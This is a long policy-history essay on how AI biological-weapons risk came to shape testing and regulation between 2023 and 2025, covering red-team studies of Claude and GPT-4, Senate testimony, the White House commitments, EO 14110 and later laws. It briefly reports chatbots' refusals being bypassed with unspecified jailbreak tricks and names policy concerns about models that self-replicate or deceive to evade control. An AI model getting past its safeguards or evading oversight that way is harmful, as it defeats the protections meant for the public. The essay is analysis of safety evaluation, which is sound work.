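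The large number of repetitions made small changes detectable. If a model answers a question correctly about half the time, ten attempts leave a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points in either direction, and 10,000 attempts reduce it to about one point. The improvement was therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Casagrande wrote that a year earlier, his team would probably have judged the risk to be low, because the models did not yet understand scientific concepts. In another year, he wrote, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available. On this view, the mistakes that made current models unreliable would protect against misuse only temporarily.

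Anthropic expected the danger to arrive within two to three years rather than five or more, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented this forecast to the Senate in July 2023. The company had found signs that larger models were more capable, and it expected further gains from connecting them to tools. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably", but that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that they would soon fill in all of them.

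The argument behind this extrapolation has four steps:

1. Current models answer some questions that normally require an expert, though not reliably.
2. Slightly older models answer the same questions less well.
3. The improvement will continue, so within a few years models will supply all the missing knowledge.
4. Many more people will then be technically capable of a large-scale biological attack.

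Gryphon's tests directly support the first two steps. For the third, Amodei relied on a general trend in AI. He measured a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Over the two to three years of the forecast, total growth would be between about 30 times (the low rate for two years) and 8,000 times (the high rate for three).

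This makes continued improvement likely, but it does not show when models would become dangerous. No formula converts a thirtyfold increase in computing power into a score on Gryphon's questions. Progress could be slow at first and then sudden, or could level off once a model has absorbed most of what is in print. Casagrande's statement does not give the scores or explain how the developers simulated the older models, so outsiders could not work out whether progress was speeding up or levelling off. He and Anthropic also drew different timetables from the work. He thought truly dangerous models might exist in 2024, while Anthropic's estimate was mid-2025 to mid-2026.

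The fourth step is the most doubtful. It assumes that missing knowledge is what stops people, and that a chatbot can provide the kind they lack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the scholar of weapons programmes, argued in an interview with Semafor that people tend to imagine a new technology developing in a straight line and forget the difficulties of those who have to use it. She thought AI might take over some of the specialists' work in a weapons project, but could not replace their tacit knowledge. Gryphon's rubric covered practical laboratory problems as well as textbook knowledge, but an expert's approval of a chatbot's advice does not show that a beginner could carry it out.

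### Was the forecast right?

Anthropic's forecast was largely right about knowledge. The company activated its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just under two years after making the forecast. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level of biological capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI was particularly concerned about people who did not really understand what they were doing.

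Test scores also rose, as Gryphon's comparison had suggested they would. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The models' many mistakes in 2023 were therefore a poor reason to dismiss that year's results, since later models soon improved.

It was much less clear whether this knowledge enabled beginners to do the work. Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 and found no sign that people with Claude did better than those with only the internet. The trial had only eight participants and used basic tasks, so it could not settle the question. The protections introduced in 2025 were precautionary and did not confirm the forecast that models could supply every missing piece.

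The forecast was also conditional, which makes it hard to refute. Anthropic was describing what might happen without safeguards, and it had already begun to add them. It reported in 2023 that simple changes to training had meaningfully reduced harmful answers, and that it had put filters on its public model to make it harder to collect several pieces of expert information in a row. If no attack followed, the safeguards might have worked, few people might have wanted to carry one out, or the danger might have been smaller than Anthropic thought.

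The extrapolation was still a fairly strong reason to prepare. Some of the early safeguards required few resources, the possible harm was enormous, and waiting for proof could have meant waiting until a dangerous model was already in use. The extrapolation was a weaker reason to rank biology above other threats, because it relied on a trend of AI systems improving at almost everything.

### Biology as a "test project"

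Anthropic's post was the most thorough public account, as of July 2023, of a developer testing for biological weapons. In it, Anthropic called the biological work a "test project". The company wanted a repeatable method of expert red teaming that it could use for many other threats to national security, and hoped that similar work would later help with problems such as deceptive AI systems. It did not explain why it tried the method on biology first.

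Anthropic had six months of expert findings on biological weapons, but it had not studied the other threats in the same way. Its earlier work with crowdworkers covered a wide range of ordinary harms, and Amodei mentioned that independent evaluators had checked its models for early signs that they might become hard to control. But he told the Senate only that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible for cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons.

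OpenAI spread its effort more evenly. The testers Murgia interviewed each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4. For 50 people, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, or roughly 40 to 150 hours for each of the thirteen fields if they divided the time equally. The division was almost certainly unequal, and Labenz alone worked far longer. Even so, Anthropic's 150 hours on biology are at the top of the range for an average field at OpenAI.

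The system card makes it possible to compare some of the dangers that OpenAI examined:

| Danger | How OpenAI tested it | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons | Specialists compared GPT-4 with search engines | Faster research, but often vague or inaccurate answers |
| Cyberattack | Outside security experts tried finding flaws, exploiting them and deceiving people | Some flaws explained and convincing emails drafted; poor at exploiting flaws |
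| Disinformation | Testers asked for propaganda and plans to spread it | Able to rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
| Acting and spreading without human control | The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave GPT-4 tools and a series of tasks | Ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources |
| A race between AI developers | Forecasters predicted the effects of different release plans | Another six months' delay and quieter publicity would slow the race |

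GPT-4 came closest to human ability in propaganda, the danger that had worried OpenAI since GPT-2. If companies had ranked dangers only by model performance, disinformation would have been ahead of biological weapons in March 2023. To put biology first, they also had to consider how many people an attack might kill and how quickly the models were improving. The GPT-4 tests measured neither, and Gryphon's comparison with older models addressed only the rate of improvement.

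Being tested first also gave biology a practical advantage. By the end of 2023 it had test questions, a marking scheme and a group of experts who knew how to get answers out of a chatbot. Gryphon was helping several developers build tests they could rerun on each new model. It had also done a second project for Anthropic, in which more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed other ways people might misuse biology, such as damaging an ecosystem or disrupting laboratories. Casagrande intended this project to prevent too narrow a view of AI safety, but it broadened the work within biology. Because Gryphon had several clients, it could also carry the same worries and test questions from one developer to another, which may be one reason the developers' later thresholds were so similar.

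Outsiders had little chance to check the findings behind this work. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, which is reasonable for questions about making weapons, and it declined to tell Semafor more about the results. The people who heard the most about the evidence were also those who could turn it into policy. Anthropic shared the findings privately with other developers and government officials, and Casagrande made the case in person at the White House with a box of test tubes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

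## Briefings, demonstrations and testimony in Washington in 2023

By the spring of 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both had findings from specialists about biological weapons, little of which was public. Officials in Washington learned of the danger through testimony and closed briefings, and by late July Amodei was calling it a grave threat to national security. Some of the people giving these warnings worried about AI that designs new pathogens, others about a chatbot that guides an untrained person through making a known one. The tests of GPT-4 and Claude had mostly examined the second risk.

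### Matheny before three committees

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, raised the subject in Congress more than two months before OpenAI's chief executive testified there. On 28 February he told the House intelligence committee that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their genes, deserved more attention. He described their dangers separately in the statement that RAND (2023) published. New biological tools, he said, could enable a state, a group or one person to construct viruses that kill many millions, while AI could produce disinformation on an unprecedented scale and new cyber weapons.

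Eight days later Matheny connected them, telling the Senate's homeland security committee that the dangers of AI included "the design of advanced biological weapons" (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). He listed this third, after cyber weapons and disinformation. Only the last of his eight recommendations mentioned biology. It was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefence, because people might use AI to design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

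Matheny gave no evidence for the claim. His few footnotes concern how countries rank in AI, China's plans and military uses. He had commented on drafts of the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI published the following week, but OpenAI's testers had failed to get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Eight days is also a short time for an assessment to change, so he may already have had the connection in mind and left it out of a speech that treated the two technologies separately.

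In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) warned an Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April about the automated development of cyber weapons but did not mention biology. The omission is unsurprising because the subcommittee deals with cybersecurity, but it suggests that speakers at that point could include biology in the national security case or leave it out to suit their audience.

In July, Amodei cited Matheny's March testimony to the Senate as expressing "similar concerns" to his own. The concerns differed more than that suggests. Matheny had spoken of designing new pathogens and Amodei was talking about know-how that attackers lack, so either claim could be true without the other.

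### The box of test tubes

Casagrande, whose company had tested Claude for Anthropic, briefed White House officials in the spring of 2023. He brought a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen test tubes. According to Bloomberg Law, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly. He told the officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose a biological agent and obtain the materials, and that AI might soon devise worse pathogens than existing ones.

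There are two accounts of where the contents of the box came from. In Bloomberg's 2024 account, Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. Anthropic let Casagrande tell the government whatever he had found, and he turned to Esvelt, the MIT biologist, to buy the synthetic DNA. A chemistry blogger quoted these passages in Chemjobber (2024), *Biological weapons from AI?*. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt himself consulted a chatbot, ChatGPT. He then put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, which a colleague took to the meeting.

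If Bloomberg is right, the box came out of Gryphon's work for Anthropic, but if The New York Times is right, it showed what a professor of genetic engineering could learn from a chatbot already open to the public. Both accounts could be partly right, because the two men may have consulted different chatbots. Nobody has published a transcript that would resolve the discrepancy.

The blogger Chemjobber was not impressed by the box or the officials, and wrote that non-scientists were easy to fool. Synthetic DNA is harmless until someone does technical laboratory work with it, and Chemjobber thought a raw steak or a strawberry plant would have worked just as well as a prop. The blogger also thought university libraries and obscure veterinary collections were probably a better source for a would-be attacker than ChatGPT.

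The steak comparison goes too far, since DNA made to order for a dangerous pathogen is a real step towards having it. But the objection is right that the box did not contain a weapon, and no beginner had tried to make one. The buyer was an MIT scientist, so the purchase is little evidence of what a stranger with no laboratory could order. Nor did anyone show that the chatbot had found something a search engine would not. The demonstration was better evidence about DNA sales than about AI, and it most directly supports stricter checks on orders, which Esvelt had recommended in 2022 for reasons that did not depend on chatbots.

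The demonstration was memorable nonetheless. Nearly three years later, New York Times reporters tried a standard method of getting past ChatGPT's filters and found that the chatbot would still discuss details of the same virus.

### Altman's two thresholds

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified on 16 May before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and require safety tests. As an example, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

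Such an agency would need a line between the models that require a licence and those that don't. Altman said that a line based on the computing power used in training would be the easiest to draw, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do. When a senator asked which abilities should count, he offered to follow up with a considered answer. The senator invited him to give an opinion anyway, and he named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

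He proposed this capability threshold for biology in the Senate four months before any developer published a safety framework, but he was answering off the cuff and mentioned manipulation first. The biological ability he chose was designing something new, as in Matheny's testimony, while his own company's system card had mainly warned about known information reaching people without scientific training.

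People remember the hearing more for his remark that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio quoted this to the same subcommittee in July with "terribly" in place of "quite", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

### An hour in an MIT classroom

Esvelt's group published its own test of coaching in June, in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful ends. The paper describes an exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", in which students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour and one computer to ask chatbots, including GPT-4, Bing and Bard, how someone might cause a pandemic.

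By the end, the chatbots had suggested four viruses and given the groups information on how someone might obtain one. The chatbots answered most questions freely. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third group encountered no refusals. The paper concluded that language models will make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists have credibly identified those agents.

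These are strong conclusions to draw from an hour of questions. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative, without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records, and that the paper drew on what the groups reported at the end. The participants had already heard experts discuss biological risks, and none of them attempted any laboratory work. There was no comparison group with only a search engine, and participants could search the internet on their own devices during the hour, so the exercise cannot separate what the chatbots contributed from what the web did.

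The group also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. It attributed this mostly to gaps in public scientific knowledge of which viruses could cause one. It thought none of the four suggestions was especially likely to succeed, which was one reason it felt able to publish. The warning therefore depended on a future discovery as well as on the chatbots, much like Esvelt's 2022 forecast.

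Some of the group's proposals are stronger than its evidence. It wanted outside specialists to test any model larger than GPT-3 before public release, and it wanted every seller of synthetic DNA to check orders. It also proposed removing the most dangerous papers from training data, and estimated that these made up less than 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. These measures would make sense even if the risk were fairly small, though removing the papers would make models less useful to virologists.

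*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper by Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford from the same month, was much more cautious. It described the risks as "still largely speculative" and called for careful studies of how much AI helps compared with the internet. In August, before any such study had come out, Vox published an article by Sandbrink with a headline saying that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy".

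### From the Security Council to the Senate

On 18 July the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the council that a system that can help people understand biology might also help them build biological weapons. He gave this as one example of misuse in a speech arguing more broadly that governments need to develop their own ability to test AI systems and not leave the technology to companies.

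A week later Amodei gave senators the findings behind the example. Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them:

| Horizon | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Now or very soon | Bias, privacy, copyright, factual errors, propaganda |
| Medium-term | Two to three years | Large-scale destruction through misuse, "particularly in the domain of biology"; shifts in power between nations |
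| Long-term | Later, no date given | Autonomous systems that people cannot control, possibly a threat to humanity as a whole |

He asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. Short-term risks were already in the news every day, and he thought long-term ones were too abstract and distant to regulate directly. He wrote that it might be best to approach long-term risks through more imminent ones "that serve as practice for them". He therefore valued work on biological risks partly as practice for later dangers. At the hearing he called testing a scaffold, meaning that a government that began by testing for one danger could go on to test for many others.

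The three horizons were less distinct at the hearing than they look in writing. Amodei told the subcommittee that the risks from truly autonomous models would come later than the biological ones but "might not be a whole lot more" than two to three years away. Bengio thought that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades off. If the gap was that small, it was a poor reason to put the long-term risks second. Amodei had a better, practical reason, which was that in 2023 researchers could write down what a would-be attacker needs to know and check whether a model could supply it, while tests for loss of control had barely begun.

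### Would the trend continue?

Amodei based his forecast that models would soon supply "all the missing pieces" on a comparison of Gryphon's results with a general trend in AI. To show how fast AI was improving, he said that the idea of an AI telling a good joke had seemed absurd two years earlier, and that chatbots now did it frequently. The example fairly illustrates how AI can surprise people, but a joke is complete in itself, while a correct answer about virology is only one of many things needed to make a biological weapon.

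He was more specific about dates in the hearing than in writing, saying he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for having restraints in place. The 2024 date was too early. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Cohere and other institutions, found in December 2024 that current models posed no immediate risk, but four months later OpenAI judged that its models were approaching its "High" level.

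The forecast did well by the developers' own judgement, but that judgement is not fully independent, because Anthropic both made the prediction and decided when its model needed stricter protections. Outside tests of knowledge also support the forecast. In one that The New York Times describes, ChatGPT did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work.

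### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

Amodei told the Senate that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that this helped keep people safe. Much of his argument depends on this premise.

Gryphon's test had not established this, since it included no comparison with search engines. The premise is also puzzling, because models learn mainly from text. Anthropic later explained that Claude's knowledge of biology comes from sources such as scientific papers, books and online discussions. A model might still infer things that nobody has written down, or combine scattered facts into advice that no single page contains. Amodei probably meant knowledge of this sort, which is hard to find or piece together but not strictly secret.

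The MIT exercise is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account. Esvelt's group argued that published instructions were already so detailed that a person would have little need for a chatbot to explain them. On that view, the chatbot is a guide to public knowledge, whereas Amodei's concern was that it could supply crucial knowledge missing from public sources. People often cited the two together, although they give different reasons for worry and call for different tests. Testing the first concern means measuring how much time and confusion a chatbot saves, while testing the second means checking whether it provides information that a diligent searcher could not find.

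Neither reason addresses the objection about hands-on skill. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, compared a virus to a Swiss watch in The New York Times and questioned whether a do-it-yourselfer could take one apart and put it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI, and Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, agreed. Kuhn said that experienced people find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one, and that some of the chatbot conversations he had seen could help them plan.

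These people don't quite match the wider range of actors Amodei warned about. The best-known recent case fits Palacios and Kuhn's concern slightly better. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an Islamic State plot. An investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that the information was already available online. The case shows that some would-be attackers will ask a chatbot, but not that the answers made a difference.

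By 2026 Anthropic was making a version of the sceptics' argument. After Esvelt obtained a recipe for a new toxin from Claude, Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, replied that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. The same reply would have applied to the box of test tubes. Sanderford still thought AI posed risks, and said the company accepted that Claude would refuse some legitimate questions as a result.

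### "Imminence and severity"

Amodei's rule for deciding what to test first was a "mix of imminence and severity". Biological weapons are the obvious candidate under this rule because the danger is both fairly near and very deadly. Imminence alone would put misinformation first, since he told the subcommittee that "we're there now", and severity alone would favour the loss of control over AI, which he thought might threaten humanity as a whole.

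Ranking risks by severity and timing is sensible, but Anthropic's tests could inform only the timing, by giving some idea of how soon a model might have enough knowledge. The severity came from older arguments about pandemics, which are much more alarming than the historical record of deliberate attacks. The New York Times counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, such as the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. This record does not refute Amodei, because AI might change who can carry out an attack, but it does mean that the ranking depended on a judgement about a kind of attack nobody has seen.

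The rule also does not single out biology. In his written recommendations, Amodei gave "top priority" to tests for the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials, but he had research to report only on biology. The cyber, chemical and nuclear dangers he also named may have been smaller, or Anthropic may not have studied them. A senator could hardly tell which was true after hearing findings from six months of expert work on biology and one sentence of suspicion about the rest.

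Anthropic later described the case for working on biological risk as a "combination of high consequences and increasing plausibility". This small change from "imminence" removes the implied date, so people can keep making the claim for years without having to admit that a deadline has passed.

Amodei also made a stronger claim when he spoke than he had in writing. His written testimony warned that, if nobody added safeguards, models might supply all the missing knowledge, which could widen the range of people with the technical capability for an attack. When he spoke, he left the condition about safeguards out of that sentence and described the result as "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", although having the technical capability for an attack is different from carrying one out. He was compressing a long text into a few minutes and mentioned Anthropic's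 own safeguards straight afterwards, but the press quoted the spoken version.

### What the senators and the press made of it

Amodei said that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting". His account is the only public description of their reaction. He also offered to brief senators privately. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned an earlier conversation in which Amodei had described how Anthropic tested for biological dangers.

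Blumenthal cited the two-year timeline in his opening remarks. Amodei had described a person misusing a model, but Blumenthal later applied the timeline to a superhuman AI that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. These dangers need different defences, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may stop a would-be terrorist but does little about a system that acts without a user.

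In the first round of questions, no senator asked about biological weapons. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked how much of Anthropic Google owned and what would happen if Google built Claude into its search engine. Amy Klobuchar brought up faked political videos and scams that imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and about how Nashville's musicians would make a living. When Hawley turned to national security in the second round, he asked where AI chips are made and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply.

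Biology had more influence on the discussion of rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the third witness, wanted the government to force models off the market for offences such as defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Bengio warned that openly released models would let people without much expertise attempt biological or cyber attacks. Blumenthal noted that Anthropic had used biosecurity experts as testers, and said that another company, which he did not name, had used graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the tests could change as people learned more.

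Bartz's Reuters report that day, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, attributed the focus to both parties, but the only person it quoted on biology was Amodei. It quoted Blumenthal on human extinction and new laws, and Hawley on the general need for safeguards. It also reported that Amodei considered AI not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon. Most of the senators never raised biological attack that afternoon, although the headline suggested it was their main subject.

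Seven companies made safety pledges at the White House four days before the testimony, so the testimony cannot have caused them, but the earlier private briefings could have. Amodei told the senators that the pledges committed companies to the kind of testing he wanted.

Semafor took a more sceptical view in November, concluding that there was not yet enough evidence that language models raised the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. Its reporter had noticed that AI researchers who warned about the danger rarely mentioned the practical difficulties that specialists kept raising, such as keeping a pathogen alive and potent while spreading it. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that virologists could not reliably predict the effects of new COVID-19 strains, even after years of intense study, so an attacker could not count on a new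 pathogen behaving as planned. The article also cited an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, who had checked the citations in a policy paper on the subject and found them unconvincing. RAND, Matheny's institute, was running a proper comparison of language models with the internet but had not yet released the final results.

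## Biology in the White House commitments and the government texts that followed

On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their strongest future models for a short list of dangers, with biological weapons listed first. Over the next three years, governments put similar lists into an executive order, summit statements, a European code and a California law.

The effect of mentioning biology depends on the kind of text. A declaration that mentions it obliges nobody to act, a pledge to test for biological risks gives companies a reason to hire biologists, and a legal definition can determine who has to report to the government. The order of a list is weak evidence of priority, because "bio" comes before "chemical" and "cyber" in the alphabet.

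### What the seven companies promised

The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. Under the first, companies test their models with their own staff and outside experts, and give "significant attention" to five subjects:

1. Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system can "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons.
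2. Cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws.
3. The effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones.
4. The ability of a model to copy itself.
5. Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The document also uses two shorter versions of the list: "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks" in the introduction and "bio, cyber, and other safety areas" in the heading of the first commitment. Both keep biological weapons but omit chemical and radiological ones, which is better evidence that biology had priority than its position in the full list.

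The phrase "barriers to entry" comes from economics, where it means whatever keeps newcomers out of a market. OpenAI's testers had worried that GPT-4 would coach beginners, while Matheny had warned about AI that designs new pathogens. The phrase fits the testers' worry better. The item also mentions design, so it covers both concerns, but its example is about more people becoming able to make a weapon.

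The other seven commitments were to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, study societal risks, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The five subjects for testing do not include disinformation, where GPT-4 had come closest to human ability. The commitment to mark AI-generated material addresses part of that problem but does not cover text.

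The pledge covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, so it required no tests of GPT-4 or Claude 2. It set no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model. Companies had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly do so. Nobody was assigned to check whether they kept the pledge.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed the announcement line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Tim Fist thought the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier systems, but noted that the pledge apparently left out narrower systems, which would exclude most biological design tools. Paul Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in the wording on releasing model weights, the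 numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and an uncensored variant of Meta's Llama 2 appeared online within a day of Llama 2's release. A company could therefore test a model for biological knowledge, train it to refuse dangerous questions, and then publish the weights without breaking its commitment.

### Who wrote the list?

Neither the text of the commitments nor the announcements list who wrote them. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. According to the White House, the companies then asked for another meeting, about cybersecurity. The announcements record no other request from the companies, and so none about biology. The administration also consulted twenty other governments, including Australia and the United Kingdom. Casagrande had already brought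 his test tubes to the White House that spring.

The White House list seems to be based on what developers had already tested. All five subjects have counterparts in the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI had published four months earlier. The card has entries on weapons, cybersecurity, interactions with other systems, risky behaviour such as self-replication, and bias. The White House list omits several of the card's other entries, including false statements, overreliance and economic effects. Weapons were fifth in OpenAI's unranked list and first in the White House's. Officials may have moved them to the top themselves, or a company may have proposed it.

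Four days later, Amodei gave the Senate his top priorities for testing, which were close to the first two items on the list. He may have helped shape the list, or he may have been repeating what his company had just signed.

The public case for putting biology there was thin. Caleb Withers of CNAS explained why biosecurity deserved a mention by citing AlphaFold 2, the experiment that generated toxic molecules, and a GPT-4 system that could plan chemical syntheses. The last two concern chemical weapons, and none of the three showed a chatbot helping anyone with a pathogen.

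Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House again gave "biosecurity and cybersecurity" as its examples of the most significant risks. Adobe, best known for image-editing software, therefore agreed to the same biological testing as OpenAI. The commitment required little of such companies unless they planned to build a model stronger than GPT-4. Cohere signed, but its later safety framework has no biological threshold.

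### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden turned parts of the pledge into legal duties. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created the category of a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

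- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

The first example repeats the July wording but adds nuclear weapons and the reference to non-experts. A model can meet the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, so companies could not avoid the category by training a model to refuse harmful requests.

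Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, they had to report any tests they had done on four subjects: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are the first four subjects of the July list, in the same order, except that the weapons item now covers only biological weapons. Companies that had not run tests on biology had no results to report on that subject.

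The order singled out biology most clearly in its computing thresholds. Until officials set more precise rules, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genetic data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also had a rule for foreign customers who used American cloud computers to train models that could be useful for cyberattacks, but that rule used the ordinary threshold of 10²⁶.

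Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences and released in February 2025, is above the biological threshold but well below the general one. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts its training at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, about 22 times the biological threshold and a forty-fourth of the general one. Melissa Hopkins, who works on biosecurity policy at Johns Hopkins University, explains that such models are treated separately because they are smaller than frontier chatbots, but their training data may give them more worrying biological abilities. The lower threshold fits awkwardly with the order's own definition, which requires a model to be useful across a wide range of contexts, but the drafters evidently wanted reports on narrow biological models anyway.

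One section of the order dealt with AI and CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". In it, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to assess the danger and the Department of Defense to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It also told its science office to write a framework for sellers of synthetic DNA, with methods for checking orders and customers. Agencies that fund biological research would then require their grantees to buy from sellers who followed the framework. Esvelt had recommended such checks in 2022.

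The order did not always list biology first. Its instruction to NIST on measuring harmful capabilities puts cybersecurity before biosecurity, and its instruction to the Department of Energy, which maintains American nuclear weapons, begins with nuclear threats. The drafters adapted each list to the agency. RAND, Matheny's institute, reportedly helped draft the order.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after the order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They were especially concerned about frontier AI in "cybersecurity and biotechnology" and about its power to amplify disinformation. Governments with very different views of AI had agreed to name biotechnology as one of a few fields of concern, though the declaration does not mention biological weapons by name and puts no duties on companies.

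At the summit, Britain also announced a permanent testing body, the AI Safety Institute. Its plans for testing misuse covered cybercrime, biological and chemical science, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. A laboratory with its own staff has a more lasting effect than a sentence in a declaration, because it keeps producing results on the subjects it hired people to study. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on security and crime. Ministers said its work would address chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias was no longer part of its remit.

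At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The pledge does not name any weapon or other danger that the thresholds had to cover. Most of the companies chose biology anyway, so by then something other than official wording was keeping it on their lists.

Ministers at the same summit warned more specifically of models that could meaningfully assist non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and separately of models that could evade human oversight. They did not include nuclear or radiological weapons in the warning.

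### Europe and California

The July list reappears in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, describes the risks that "international approaches" had identified. It starts with Bletchley's concern about misuse and control, then covers all five subjects from the White House list in their original order, including the phrase about barriers to entry. By then, the first item also included nuclear weapons. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, had published a code of conduct with a similar list in October 2023.

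The governments were partly copying earlier texts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they had each examined the risks and reached the same conclusion. The same may be true of the companies' very similar thresholds, because the leading American developers had all signed the White House commitments, with their sentence about barriers to entry, before any of them published a safety framework.

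In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. It requires those with the most capable models to assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. For weapons, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the damage they could do. The second part covers skilled attackers who use design tools, whom the July 2023 wording had mostly left out. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must still meet their duties under the Act.

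California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law recognises three ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. The law gives biological weapons no priority over chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

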